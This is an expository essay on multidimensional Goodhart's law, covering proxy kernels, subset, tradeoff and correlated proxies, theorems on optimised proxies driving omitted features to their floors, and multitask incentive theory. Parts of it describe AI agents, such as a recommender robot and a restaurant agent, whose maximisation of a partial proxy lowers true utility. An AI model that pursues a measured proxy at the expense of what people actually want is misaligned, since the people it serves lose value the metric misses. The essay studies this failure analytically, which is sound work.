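# Multidimensional Goodhart's law: how proxy metrics fail when the true goal has several coordinates

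## What does it mean for a proxy to be blind to part of a goal?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start using it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on the UK's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy after 1971. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", wording that Goodhart (2006) repeated in an article on the European Central Bank. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern condensed a remark by Keith Hoskin into the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *Improving ratings*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities.

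A proxy is a single number that people measure and optimise in place of what they want. For example, a school may work to raise exam marks because it cannot measure education. What people want usually has several parts, which can change while the number stays the same. The multidimensional form of Goodhart's law concerns this case.

Much of the literature on Goodhart's law sets this question aside by treating the goal as a single quantity. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four mechanisms. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise (regressional). Strong selection can reach extreme states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds (extremal). An intervention can break the causal link between the two (causal), and other agents with their own aims can exploit the measure (adversarial). Both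 the goal and the proxy are functions that assign one number to each state of the world. In a footnote, they write that their presentation "assumes a single-dimensional case" and add that several metrics together follow similar dynamics. A later formalisation, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), also uses single quantities, with M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them.

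A single number for the gap between proxy and goal measures the size of a shortfall. If marks go up by ten points and education by four, the gap has grown by six. That number doesn't show what changed, for example that the students got faster at past papers and forgot more of the subject by the summer.

### Three kinds of proxy

One way a proxy can differ from its goal is by leaving out some of what the goal depends on. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives familiar examples of proxies, such as counting steps when we care about health, or citations when we care about good research. In his main model, the state of the world is a list of n numbers, which he calls features. True utility, his term for how good the state is, depends on all n features, while what he calls a subset proxy depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. A university department that maximises its publication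 count is using a subset proxy, because the count does not depend on the papers' significance or originality. Neth motivates the model by noting that people tend to leave out what they cannot easily measure.

A proxy can fail even when it leaves nothing out. Suppose the true utility is αx + βy, where the weights α and β express how much x and y matter, but nobody knows the weights. A natural stopgap is x + y, which includes both features but gets their relative importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take up Neth's suggestion and call such measures tradeoff proxies. In their simplest case, people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. In their longer example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve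 many meals, or expensive ones and serve fewer. Some tradeoff proxies reach their highest attainable value at the cheap end of that range, where the restaurant has given up satisfaction entirely, even though every one of them rises when satisfaction rises and nothing else changes.

Neth's remaining kind of proxy is defined on different features from the goal, and people adopt it because those features usually go along with the ones they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this precisely for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by maximising a numerical reward. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions produced by a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which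 a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, the proxy is average vehicle speed, and the base policy is a common model of human driving. The proxy and the true reward correlate under that policy because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. The definition doesn't limit how far they can diverge in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

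Real metrics are often blind in more than one way. A step count, for example, leaves out diet and is more a correlate of fitness than a component of it.

### Outcomes, moves and the kernel

The same linear algebra describes all of these cases. An outcome can be written as a list of numbers. For a student, the list could be (x, y), where x is exam skill and y is lasting understanding, so a student with 50 units of exam skill and 30 of lasting understanding is (50, 30). The true goal is a map from outcomes to goal coordinates, which are the separately varying parts of what the school wants. Here the map returns x and y unchanged, but in general it may have to compute them, for example from a list of hours spent on twenty topics. The proxy m is a map from outcomes to one number. If the exam rewards both qualities equally, so that m = x + y, this student scores 80.

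A move is a change from one outcome to another, and it is feasible if both outcomes are attainable. For example, the move (1, −1) adds one unit of exam skill and removes one unit of understanding. It takes the student from (50, 30) to (51, 29), and twenty such moves lead to (70, 10). The score is 80 at all three outcomes. A proxy is blind to a move if the move leaves the proxy unchanged, and the set of all such moves is the proxy's kernel.

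For any linear proxy m = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, a move d = (d₁, …, dₙ) changes the score by w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ, wherever it starts. The kernel therefore consists of the moves for which this sum is zero. Its size follows directly. If at least one weight is not zero, say wₙ, then we can choose the other n − 1 entries of d however we like and solve for the last one:

dₙ = −(w₁d₁ + … + wₙ₋₁dₙ₋₁) / wₙ

There are n − 1 free choices, so the kernel has dimension n − 1. For example, it is a line when there are two coordinates and has 99 dimensions when there are a hundred. The standard derivation uses the rank of a linear map, which is the number of independent quantities in its output. Rank and kernel dimension always add up to n, and a non-zero map to a single number has rank 1, which leaves n − 1 for the kernel.

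The kinds of proxy differ only in where their kernels lie. A subset proxy gives some feature zero weight, so a move that changes only that feature is in the kernel. For the tradeoff proxy a + 2b, the move (−2, 1) is in the kernel because −2 + 2 = 0, but it changes the true value 2a + b by −4 + 1 = −3. A proxy that includes every feature can therefore still be blind to a real loss. With a correlated proxy such as average speed, any change in commute time at constant speed is in the kernel. Commute times vary relatively little in this way in ordinary traffic, which is why speed looked like a good measure. But that correlation describes past behaviour, and the kernel, as a property of the formula, also covers outcomes nobody has seen yet.

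Few real measures are simple sums. Suppose a restaurant manager tracks m = xy, the number of meals x times the average rating y, in units that make the current outcome (2, 3) and the score 6. For a curved proxy like this, we use the gradient, which lists the rate at which m changes per unit of each coordinate. The gradient of xy is (y, x), which is (3, 2) here. A small move d = (d₁, d₂) changes m by approximately 3d₁ + 2d₂, so the score's rate of change in the direction (2, −3) is zero at this point. The lecture notes *Directional Derivatives and Gradient Vectors* give the general rule that a function's rate of change is zero in every direction perpendicular to a non-zero gradient, and that the gradient is perpendicular to the curve of equal value through the point.

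Moving in the direction (2, −3) leaves the score unchanged only for the moment, because a full step ends at (4, 0), where the score is 0. To stay at 6, the manager has to follow the curve through (3, 2) and (6, 1). The kernel of a curved proxy therefore consists of moves along a surface of equal proxy value, and its directions depend on the starting point. Around any point with a non-zero gradient, that surface again has n − 1 dimensions, but where the gradient is zero, it may not. For example, x² + y² equals 0 only at the origin, so every move away from the origin changes its value.

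### Why a large kernel proves nothing

Every non-zero linear proxy on a hundred coordinates has 99 blind dimensions, whether the proxy is good or bad, so that number doesn't measure danger. Suppose a school values exam skill and understanding equally and wants only the largest possible x + y. Then m = x + y is a perfect measure of its goal, even though it has the same kernel as before.

Even blindness to something that matters need not do harm. Neth gives a case in which the attainable outcomes are those with x + y ≤ 5 (plus lower bounds on both features), true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Set the lower bounds at zero. At (2, 2) true utility is 6, and the move (1, 0) raises it to 7 without any effect on the proxy, so the proxy misses something of value. Yet whoever maximises y ends at (0, 5), with a true utility of 10, the best that anyone can attain. Each unit of y costs as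 much of the common limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much, so neglecting x happens to be the right policy. Proxy failure, a fall in the true goal caused by optimising the proxy, does not occur here at any level of optimisation pressure, that is, however far the process pushes towards the highest attainable proxy value. (Utility can dip along a roundabout route, but the endpoint is the best one.)

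The contents of the kernel matter more than its size. Three everyday cases show how much the contents can vary, even with the same proxy, x + y, and the same move, (1, −1).

A direction is redundant if it exists only in the notation, because moving along it leads to a second description of the same outcome. Suppose a recipe lists butter on two lines, x grams and y grams, and the cook adds both together. Moving a gram from one line to the other, in the direction (1, −1), changes the recipe card but not the dough. A direction is also redundant if it leads to a description of no possible outcome. Someone who records a room's temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit as two separate coordinates can write down a move that raises the Fahrenheit reading and keeps the Celsius reading fixed, but no room's temperature can change that way.

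Now let x and y be the balances of two savings accounts with the same bank on the same terms, held by someone who cares only about the total. Transferring a pound from one account to the other changes both balances but leaves the saver exactly as well off. This is an indifferent direction, one that changes the outcome but leaves the true goal unchanged.

The remaining case is the student who trades a unit of understanding for a unit of exam skill. This direction is substantive if the student can feasibly move along it, for example by spending an hour of revision on past papers instead of the subject itself, and if the move changes the true goal. A loss that the proxy doesn't detect can occur only along a substantive direction.

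The proxy is x + y in the kitchen, the bank and the school, so the formula alone can't show which case holds. To tell, we need to know how the coordinates describe outcomes, which outcomes are attainable, and what people want from them. Counting dimensions can help with the first, since it can reveal coordinates that repeat each other.

The reverse mismatch is a spurious direction, a change that affects the proxy but not the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes the test scores, which alters the proxy even though the students have learned nothing. A spurious direction lies outside the kernel because the proxy responds to it. A metric can have both problems at once, and removing one does not remove the other.

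### A goal as a list and a goal as one value

Whether a direction is indifferent or substantive depends on how one states the goal. Cross and colleagues distinguish the list of attributes L(x) = (L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)), each describing an aspect of the world x that people care about, from a single value U(L(x)), which combines the attributes according to some set of trade-offs. A school can likewise state its goal as the pair (exam skill, understanding) or as one value with agreed weights.

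If the goal is left as a pair, the move (1, −1) changes it, so the direction is substantive. If the goal is a sum with agreed weights, whether the direction is substantive depends on the weights. If the school values x + y, the move leaves the total unchanged and the direction is indifferent. If it values x + 3y, the move changes the total by 1 − 3 = −2. If it values 3x + y, the same move raises the total by 2, and the opposite move, (−1, 1), lowers it.

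Keeping the goal as a list means nobody has to agree on weights, which can be hard to do. Neth points out that when the features are the well-being of different people, a true utility function presupposes a way to compare one person's welfare with another's, a problem he sets aside. Without weights, though, we can tell that the pair has changed but not always whether it has become worse. Cross and colleagues use an ordering that needs no weights, in which one outcome ranks below another if it is lower on at least one attribute and higher on none. Every value function that increases in each attribute also ranks that outcome lower. When a proxy gives every coordinate a positive weight, no move in its kernel can produce such a pair of outcomes, because the weighted changes have to cancel and so something must rise whenever something falls. A subset proxy does allow such moves. If the exam tests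 technique alone, the move (0, −1) is in its kernel, and the student loses understanding and gains nothing in return, which is a loss under any choice of positive weights.

The two readings diverge in Neth's case with the limit x + y ≤ 5. Moving from (2, 2) to (0, 5) raises the weighted value x + 2y from 6 to 10. But someone who treats the goal as a list sees y more than double and x fall to its minimum, and can't call this a success without first settling the weights.

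To sort kernel directions into indifferent and substantive, people need to agree on weights only far enough to settle which outcomes are equally good. They don't need a common scale for how good those outcomes are. Decision theorists usually treat a utility function u as interchangeable with au + b for any positive a, because both rank all prospects the same way. Replacing u with au + b multiplies every change in value by a, so a change of zero stays zero.

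Neither way of stating the goal determines which direction an optimiser will take. If a loss leaves a linear proxy's score unchanged, so does the opposite move, which is a gain. Optimisation favours the loss only if something else links the neglected coordinate to the proxy, such as a limited budget that both draw on.

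## Why does raising the proxy lower the goal?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when the proxy and the neglected parts of the goal draw on the same limited resources. In their model, a designer can write down only part of what she wants, and a robot maximises that part. The same mathematics applies to a school or a university department. Neth builds on this model, as do Cross and colleagues.

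In the model, a state of the world is again a list of features, and true utility rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. A cost function C also rises with every feature, and a state s is attainable only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature has a lower bound, or floor. The proxy is a subset proxy that rises with each feature it includes. True utility, cost and the proxy are all continuous. Optimisation is a path through attainable states along which the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about the path, because the designer may know nothing about how the robot works.

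Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. When the researchers simulated raising this proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. They also tried every other pair of features as the proxy, and each pair eventually left true utility below its starting level.

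A small calculation shows why true utility rises and then falls. Suppose every feature has a floor of zero, revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6. True utility is then 16, and the squares add up to 80. The robot can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which brings true utility to 19.5. To raise them further, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. True utility reaches 20 when all four features are at 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

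### Why omitted features end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any proxy in the model that includes only some of the goal's features. If the optimisation settles at a state, every feature the proxy omits has its lowest possible value there.

Maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature down to its floor. Suppose the process has settled at a state where one of these features, say diversity, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly leaves the score unchanged because the proxy doesn't include diversity, so this move is in the kernel. But it reduces the cost, which depends on every feature. Since the cost function is continuous, the freed budget allows a small increase in revenue, which raises the proxy. The process therefore had not reached the maximum. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

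A cut and a rise in diversity are both in the kernel, but only the cut releases resources.

The argument therefore depends on the assumption that reducing any feature always frees resources for the others. Suppose instead that a student's exam skill x can't exceed her understanding y, and that her study time limits x + y to 80. Maximising x now leads to (40, 40), which also maximises the goal x + y. Understanding stays far above its minimum because any cut in y would lower the highest attainable x. The two features compete for study time, but exam skill also depends on understanding. The model assumes that features only compete, and whether a real pair does is an empirical question.

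The proof doesn't use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers proxies that are correlated with true utility. If people care only about x but measure y, and both use up resources, then maximising y pushes x to its minimum and the correlation disappears. For the same reason, the theorem alone can't show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the result "may not even be suboptimal". The theorem also describes only where the process ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

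### A worked example with two features

Neth illustrates the model with two features, which could be happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, both floors are zero, and the attainable states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the budget that feature uses. For example, x = 3 uses 8 of the 20 budget units and x = 4 uses 16. The best state splits the budget evenly, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, which puts both features at about 3.32 and the goal at about 6.64.

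Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is x alone. By the theorem, y ends at zero, where it still uses one unit of the budget because 2⁰ = 1. The remaining 19 units let x reach about 4.25, so the goal also ends at about 4.25.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on the starting point. Neth gives the example of starting at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and ending up with a loss. The table shows one natural route from there, which uses up the spare budget first and then trades y for x.

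| State (x, y) | Budget used | Goal x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 |

Each unit cut from y raises x by less than the one before. Cutting y from 3 to 2 raises x by 0.42, but cutting it from 1 to 0 raises x by only 0.08. The proxy increases at every step, so someone watching only the score can't tell that the trades have stopped being worthwhile.

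A start at (2, 2) has a goal of 4 and uses only 8 units of budget. Someone who maximises x from there can go straight to (4, 2), where the goal is 6, but continuing to maximise x leads to the same endpoint as before, where the goal is 4.25. This is slightly better than the initial 4, so optimising the proxy beats doing nothing, although stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better.

Neth defines two measures that separate these comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best attainable state, which is 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4 for either start. Actual proxy loss is the fall from the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). A metric can therefore be far from ideal and still improve on a poor starting state.

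### When the loss has no limit

In the worked example, the goal stops falling when y reaches its floor of zero. If y could fall to −1, the process would end with x at about 4.29 and a goal of 3.29, so even a process starting at (2, 2) would lower the goal. With a floor of −10, the goal would end near −5.7. Each further cut to y would still raise the proxy, but only slightly, because x can never exceed 4.33.

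Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when losses of this kind can grow without limit. It relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every utility level u, the set of states that have utility at least u and satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually exceed the budget or fall below utility u.

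Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any proxy that leaves out some features, any one of those omitted features, and any level u of true utility, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower if the omitted feature's lowest possible value is low enough.

The proof that Compactness is enough builds on the earlier argument. Compactness ensures that, among the attainable states with true utility of at least u, one state, s*, has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted feature slightly from s* frees resources to raise an included one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is attainable and has a higher score than s*. By the definition of s*, any attainable state with a higher score has true utility below u. An optimiser that approaches the maximum score eventually passes the score of s*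 and stays above it, and from then on true utility is below u.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason Compactness holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the extra utility from a little more of it divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows, utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each feature, and the marginal cost of a feature never gets arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, raising one feature ever higher must eventually lose more utility from the others than it adds.

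Neth's case with the limit x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y has no diminishing returns, since a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x. Without floors, someone could therefore move to (−96, 50), or any distance further in that direction, and still have a utility of 4. Compactness then fails, so a loss is no longer guaranteed. Maximising y is harmless in this case wherever the floors are.

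Neth argues that Compactness is a poor explanation of ordinary proxy failure because the theorem guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. For example, the start at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness but still ends with a gain because y can't go below zero. How much this matters depends on the feature. Content diversity can't drop below one item repeated forever, but it is hard to say what the lowest possible level of a community's well-being is.

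He also objects that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility never falls below some value, and u is at or below that value, then every state has utility of at least u, so the set in the condition contains every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. That set is unbounded because lowering a feature never puts a state over budget, so Compactness fails.

A lower limit on utility doesn't necessarily make a proxy safer. Neth replaces x + y in the worked example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order as before. Maximising x from (3, 3) still lowers true utility, from 0.998 to 0.986. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns arbitrarily large losses and so needs utility to have no lower bound. But most people who worry about exam marks or publication counts want to know whether things will get worse than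 they are now, and Compactness is the wrong condition for answering that question.

### Neth's balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. One is Minimal Balance, which holds if every attainable state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The first theorem shows that all the omitted features are at their floors when the proxy reaches its maximum. Under Minimal Balance, such a state can't maximise true utility, so ideal proxy loss is positive.

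Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some feature that the proxy omits starts above its floor, and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then leave the true goal lower than it was at the start, so actual proxy loss is positive too.

The worked example satisfies Minimal Balance because y is about 3.32 at the best point. Actual Balance holds when the start is (3, 3), because no attainable state with y = 0 has a goal above 4.25. It fails when the start is (2, 2), because the goal there is 4, which is below 4.25.

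Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. We can see this by adding a third feature z to the worked example, with a floor of zero, a goal of x + y + z and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 21. At the starting point (2, 2, 1), the goal is 5. Setting only y to zero need not lower the goal, because x and z can then share 20 units of budget and reach a total of 6.64. The same is true of setting only z to zero, so Actual Balance fails. But maximising x sets both y and z to zero, which lowers the goal to 4.25, a loss of 0.75. Checking the omitted features one at a time can therefore miss the damage from losing all of them.

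Both conditions assume less than Compactness about how people measure utility. Compactness still holds if someone replaces u with au + b for a positive a, but not after the rescaling between 0 and 1. Actual Balance uses only comparisons between better and worse states, so it still holds after any rescaling that preserves their order. Minimal Balance requires agreement only on which attainable states are best.

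Neth defends Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining, in which the features are parties dividing fixed resources and the proxy represents only some of them. A good settlement, he suggests, would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. He defends Actual Balance on the grounds that there is usually some reason for the way things are. A department whose papers have some significance today would probably do worse if it cut their significance to the minimum, however many more papers it published.

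These are reasons to expect balance in many cases, but the best state can also leave one feature at zero. With the limit x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y, the best state has x = 0. Neth gives a further example in which returns diminish and Compactness holds, but Minimal Balance fails. The limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, the floors are zero and the proxy is y. The omitted feature, x, uses 8 units of the budget at x = 0 and 16 at x = 1. The best attainable state is (0, 3.58), with a utility of 7.17, whereas a state with x = 1 can reach at most 5. Maximising y leads to the same state as maximising true utility.

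### Why harm starts near the frontier

Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* is about where optimisation begins, whereas the balance conditions describe where it ends. He starts from the observation that maximising an inaccurate proxy still improves the goal on average if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. A model of Goodhart's law therefore needs something besides inaccuracy.

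In an old story, planners judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number is a good guide for deciding how many machines to install, because machines affect the value only through the number, but it is a bad guide for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails and makes each one smaller.

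Even then, raising the proxy may help a factory with a badly chosen mould. If its nails are too big to be useful, a smaller mould improves both their number and their size. The conflict begins only once the factory reaches a Pareto-optimal point, where no feature can improve without another getting worse. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such points. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it consists of the states that use the whole budget, such as every row after the first in the table above.

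Wentworth expects most real systems to start on or near the frontier. Everyone in a business agrees to changes that improve one performance indicator and harm none, so the remaining disputes are over trade-offs, such as sales wanting more nails and quality assurance wanting better ones. He bases this on how firms tend to behave and offers no data. His claim probably fits an established factory better than a new programme where nobody has yet made the easy improvements.

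From a starting point on the frontier, raising the proxy always worsens some other feature, but the goal may still rise for a while. A needlessly perfectionist factory might start at the equivalent of (1, 4.17) in Neth's example, making very few nails, but excellent ones, with a goal of 5.17. Pushing for quantity would first raise the goal to its maximum of 6.64, then lower it to 4.25.

In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested a two-dimensional version with the goal x + y and the proxy x, and a reply changed the limit to x² + y² < 1, the inside of a circle. Raising x alone improves the goal almost everywhere in the circle, until the boundary is reached. According to the reply, the interior is needed to explain why x looked like a good proxy. People who learn to trust a metric while resources are plentiful may keep trusting it when raising it further means giving up something else.

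All this assumes an efficient optimiser, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as one that lowers omitted features only in order to raise the proxy. They use the same assumption when they show that switching proxies over time can help. Without it, a robot could gain a tiny amount ε of an included feature while destroying 1/ε of an omitted one, and its score would still rise. It could do this anywhere, even with plenty of budget left, so Wentworth's argument that harm must wait until the optimiser reaches the frontier holds only for efficient optimisers.

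### Proxies that leave nothing out

The first theorem applies only to proxies that omit a feature. A tradeoff proxy omits none, so in the model optimising it always leads to the frontier, where the features can't all be improved at once. Even so, Cross and colleagues prove that when the set of attainable states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to bring true utility down to a given level η or lower, in the limit of unlimited optimisation, if and only if the frontier contains a point whose true utility is η or less.

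In the worked example, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, which are worth 4.25. The proxies that lead there are easy to find. Let the proxy be wx + y, where w is the weight on x and the goal is still x + y. At the proxy's maximum, the last bit of budget must raise the score equally whether it goes to x or to y, which means that 2ˣ = w·2ʸ. Substituting this into 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20 gives

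2ʸ = 20/(1 + w).

Starting from (3, 3), where the goal is 6, the process with w = 3 ends at about (3.91, 2.32) and raises the goal to 6.23. With w = 4, it ends at (4, 2), and the goal is again 6. With w = 9, the goal drops to 5.17. From w = 19 upwards, y ends at zero, and the proxy has the same optimum as one that ignores y. Including a feature therefore protects it only if its weight is large enough, though in this example a threefold error is tolerable.

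The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but Cross and colleagues leave open how likely a training process is to produce one. They also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst attainable state only if no other attainable state is at least as good on every attribute. One of their diagrams shows a rhombus with such a corner, but they describe this case as "not terribly natural". It can't happen in the worked example, because the worst state is (0, 0) and every other attainable state improves on it.

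### Necessary but not sufficient

A loss in this model requires a substantive direction in the kernel. If there were none, any two attainable states with the same score would be equally good. Suppose the features that the proxy includes are then gradually lowered from a high-scoring state. Every state along the way is attainable because the cost only falls. The score passes through every lower value that the floors allow, and true utility falls with it. Each lower score therefore has at least one attainable state that is worse than the original, and since all attainable states with that score are equally good, they are all worse. A higher score would then always mean a better state, so raising the proxy could not lower the goal.

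A substantive direction doesn't guarantee that raising the proxy will lower true utility. True utility depends on every feature, so any omitted feature with room to move gives the proxy a substantive direction. Yet maximising Neth's proxy y leads to the best attainable state under both x + y ≤ 5 and 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x under 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 drives y to zero from either start, but true utility falls only from the start at (3, 3), which was better than the end state.

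## How much of the goal can a single number still deliver?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value. An employer who pays for measured results can push less hard by offering a smaller bonus. Economists have worked out how much she can gain from a single measure if she sets the bonus well.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) began the line of work known as multitask incentive theory. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills that standardised exams test.

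### The best bonus

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version of the model. A principal, such as a school, hires an agent, such as a teacher, who divides her effort among several tasks, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Her effort is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ to the school, so fᵢ is the value of one unit of effort on task i. The proxy is her score, g·a, where gᵢ is the number of points that one unit of effort on task i adds. No court could verify f·a, so the school pays a salary s plus a bonus b for each point. Effort costs the teacher ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + … + aₙ²) in money terms. Luck may also affect the value and the score, but it averages out if neither side minds risk.

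The teacher maximises her pay minus her cost, s + b(g·a) − ½|a|². One more small unit of effort on task i earns her bgᵢ and costs her aᵢ, so she stops when the two are equal:

a = bg.

The bonus therefore controls how hard she works but not how she divides her effort. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) also makes this point. A single number can't change the division, but adding a second measure that rewards a different mix of tasks could.

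The salary only moves money between the two sides, so both can gain by choosing the bonus that maximises the surplus, which is the value of the effort minus its cost. The surplus is the true goal in this model. Substituting a = bg gives

S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

The slope of S is f·g − b|g|², which is zero at

b* = f·g / |g|²,

where the surplus is (f·g)² / (2|g|²). If the school could choose the teacher's efforts directly, it would maximise f·a − ½|a|² by setting a = f, for a surplus of ½|f|². The best bonus therefore achieves the fraction

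(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

of the attainable maximum, where θ is the angle between f and g. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the same fraction. Gibbons gives the same b*, written as (|f|/|g|) cos θ, as do Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*.

The missing fraction, sin²θ, comes from the part of f that lies in the proxy's kernel. The surplus from any effort a equals ½|f|² − ½|f − a|², so the school wants a to be as close to f as possible. But a single bonus can only produce efforts that are multiples of g. The closest of these to f is b*g, and the remainder, f − b*g, is perpendicular to g, so it lies in the kernel. The loss is half the squared length of this remainder.

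### A measure at 45 degrees

Suppose a₁ is effort on basic skills and a₂ is effort on reasoning. The school values them equally, so f = (1, 1), but the exam tests only basic skills, so g = (1, 0). Then b* = 1 and the teacher chooses (1, 0), which is worth 1 and costs ½, leaving a surplus of ½. The ideal choice, (1, 1), is worth 2 and costs 1, leaving a surplus of 1. The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, and the school gets half of the maximum surplus.

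The surplus at other bonus rates is b − ½b². At b = ½ it is 0.375, and at b = 2 it is back to zero. At b = 3, the teacher puts three units of effort into basic skills, which are worth 3 but cost her 4.5, so the surplus is −1.5. In general, S(b) = ½b|g|²(2b* − b), so whenever b* is positive, a bonus above twice b* makes the surplus negative. The school bears this loss, because nobody would take the job without a salary high enough to make up for the effort. The exam score and the value of the teaching, f·a = b, both keep rising with the bonus, so the harm from too large a bonus in this example comes from the cost of effort.

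Measures with different faults can have the same angle. Gibbons also considers a score that rewards an activity with no value, which corresponds to f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Here b* is ½ and the school again gets half of the maximum, but the loss now comes from a spurious direction, effort that raises the score without helping anyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention an example from 1989, when a South Carolina teacher gave her classes test answers to improve her own performance rating.

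A tradeoff proxy can do somewhat better. If people value 2a₁ + a₂ and the proxy is a₁ + 2a₂, as in Cross and colleagues' simplest case, cos²θ is 16/25, or 64 per cent. For a subset proxy that gives equal weight to k of n equally valuable tasks, cos²θ is k/n.

### Why the angle depends on the cost of effort

These results assume that every task is equally hard and that work on one task doesn't make another harder or easier. Otherwise, the ordinary angle between f and g can be misleading.

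Suppose the school measures effort in hours and then starts recording time spent on reasoning in half-hours. Each half-hour is worth ½, so f becomes (1, ½) and the angle to g = (1, 0) shrinks from 45 to about 27 degrees. The squared cosine rises to 0.8, although nothing about the school has changed. This happens because the old cost formula treats each half-hour of reasoning as a full hour. Once we correct the formula, the fraction is again ½.

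A more general cost function is ½aᵀKa, where K is a symmetric matrix, or table of numbers, that gives every non-zero effort a positive cost. Its diagonal entries describe how costly each task is, and the others describe how the tasks interact. The teacher now chooses a = bK⁻¹g, and the best bonus is

b* = fᵀK⁻¹g / gᵀK⁻¹g.

The fraction of the maximum surplus becomes

(fᵀK⁻¹g)² / [(fᵀK⁻¹f)(gᵀK⁻¹g)].

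This is still a squared cosine, but K⁻¹ now defines lengths and angles. The angle between any two objectives, including reward functions in reinforcement learning, depends on the choice of inner product.

If reasoning is four times as hard for a teacher to teach as basic skills, the exam that ignores reasoning achieves 80 per cent of the maximum. The school loses little because the ideal amount of effort on reasoning is only a quarter of a unit. That ideal rises to four units if reasoning is only a quarter as hard to teach as basic skills, and the exam then achieves only 20 per cent. Thiele treats such differences as differences in ability, so the same exam may work well with one teacher and badly with another.

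Interactions between tasks also matter. Let the cost be ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ca₁a₂, with c between −1 and 1. Work on one task makes the other harder when c is positive and easier when c is negative. For example, reasoning may be easier to teach to students who know the basics. Zero effort means whatever the teacher would do on her salary alone, so negative effort means doing less than that. With f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the results are as follows.

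| c | Best bonus | Teacher's effort (a₁, a₂) | Fraction of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | (2, 1) | 75% |
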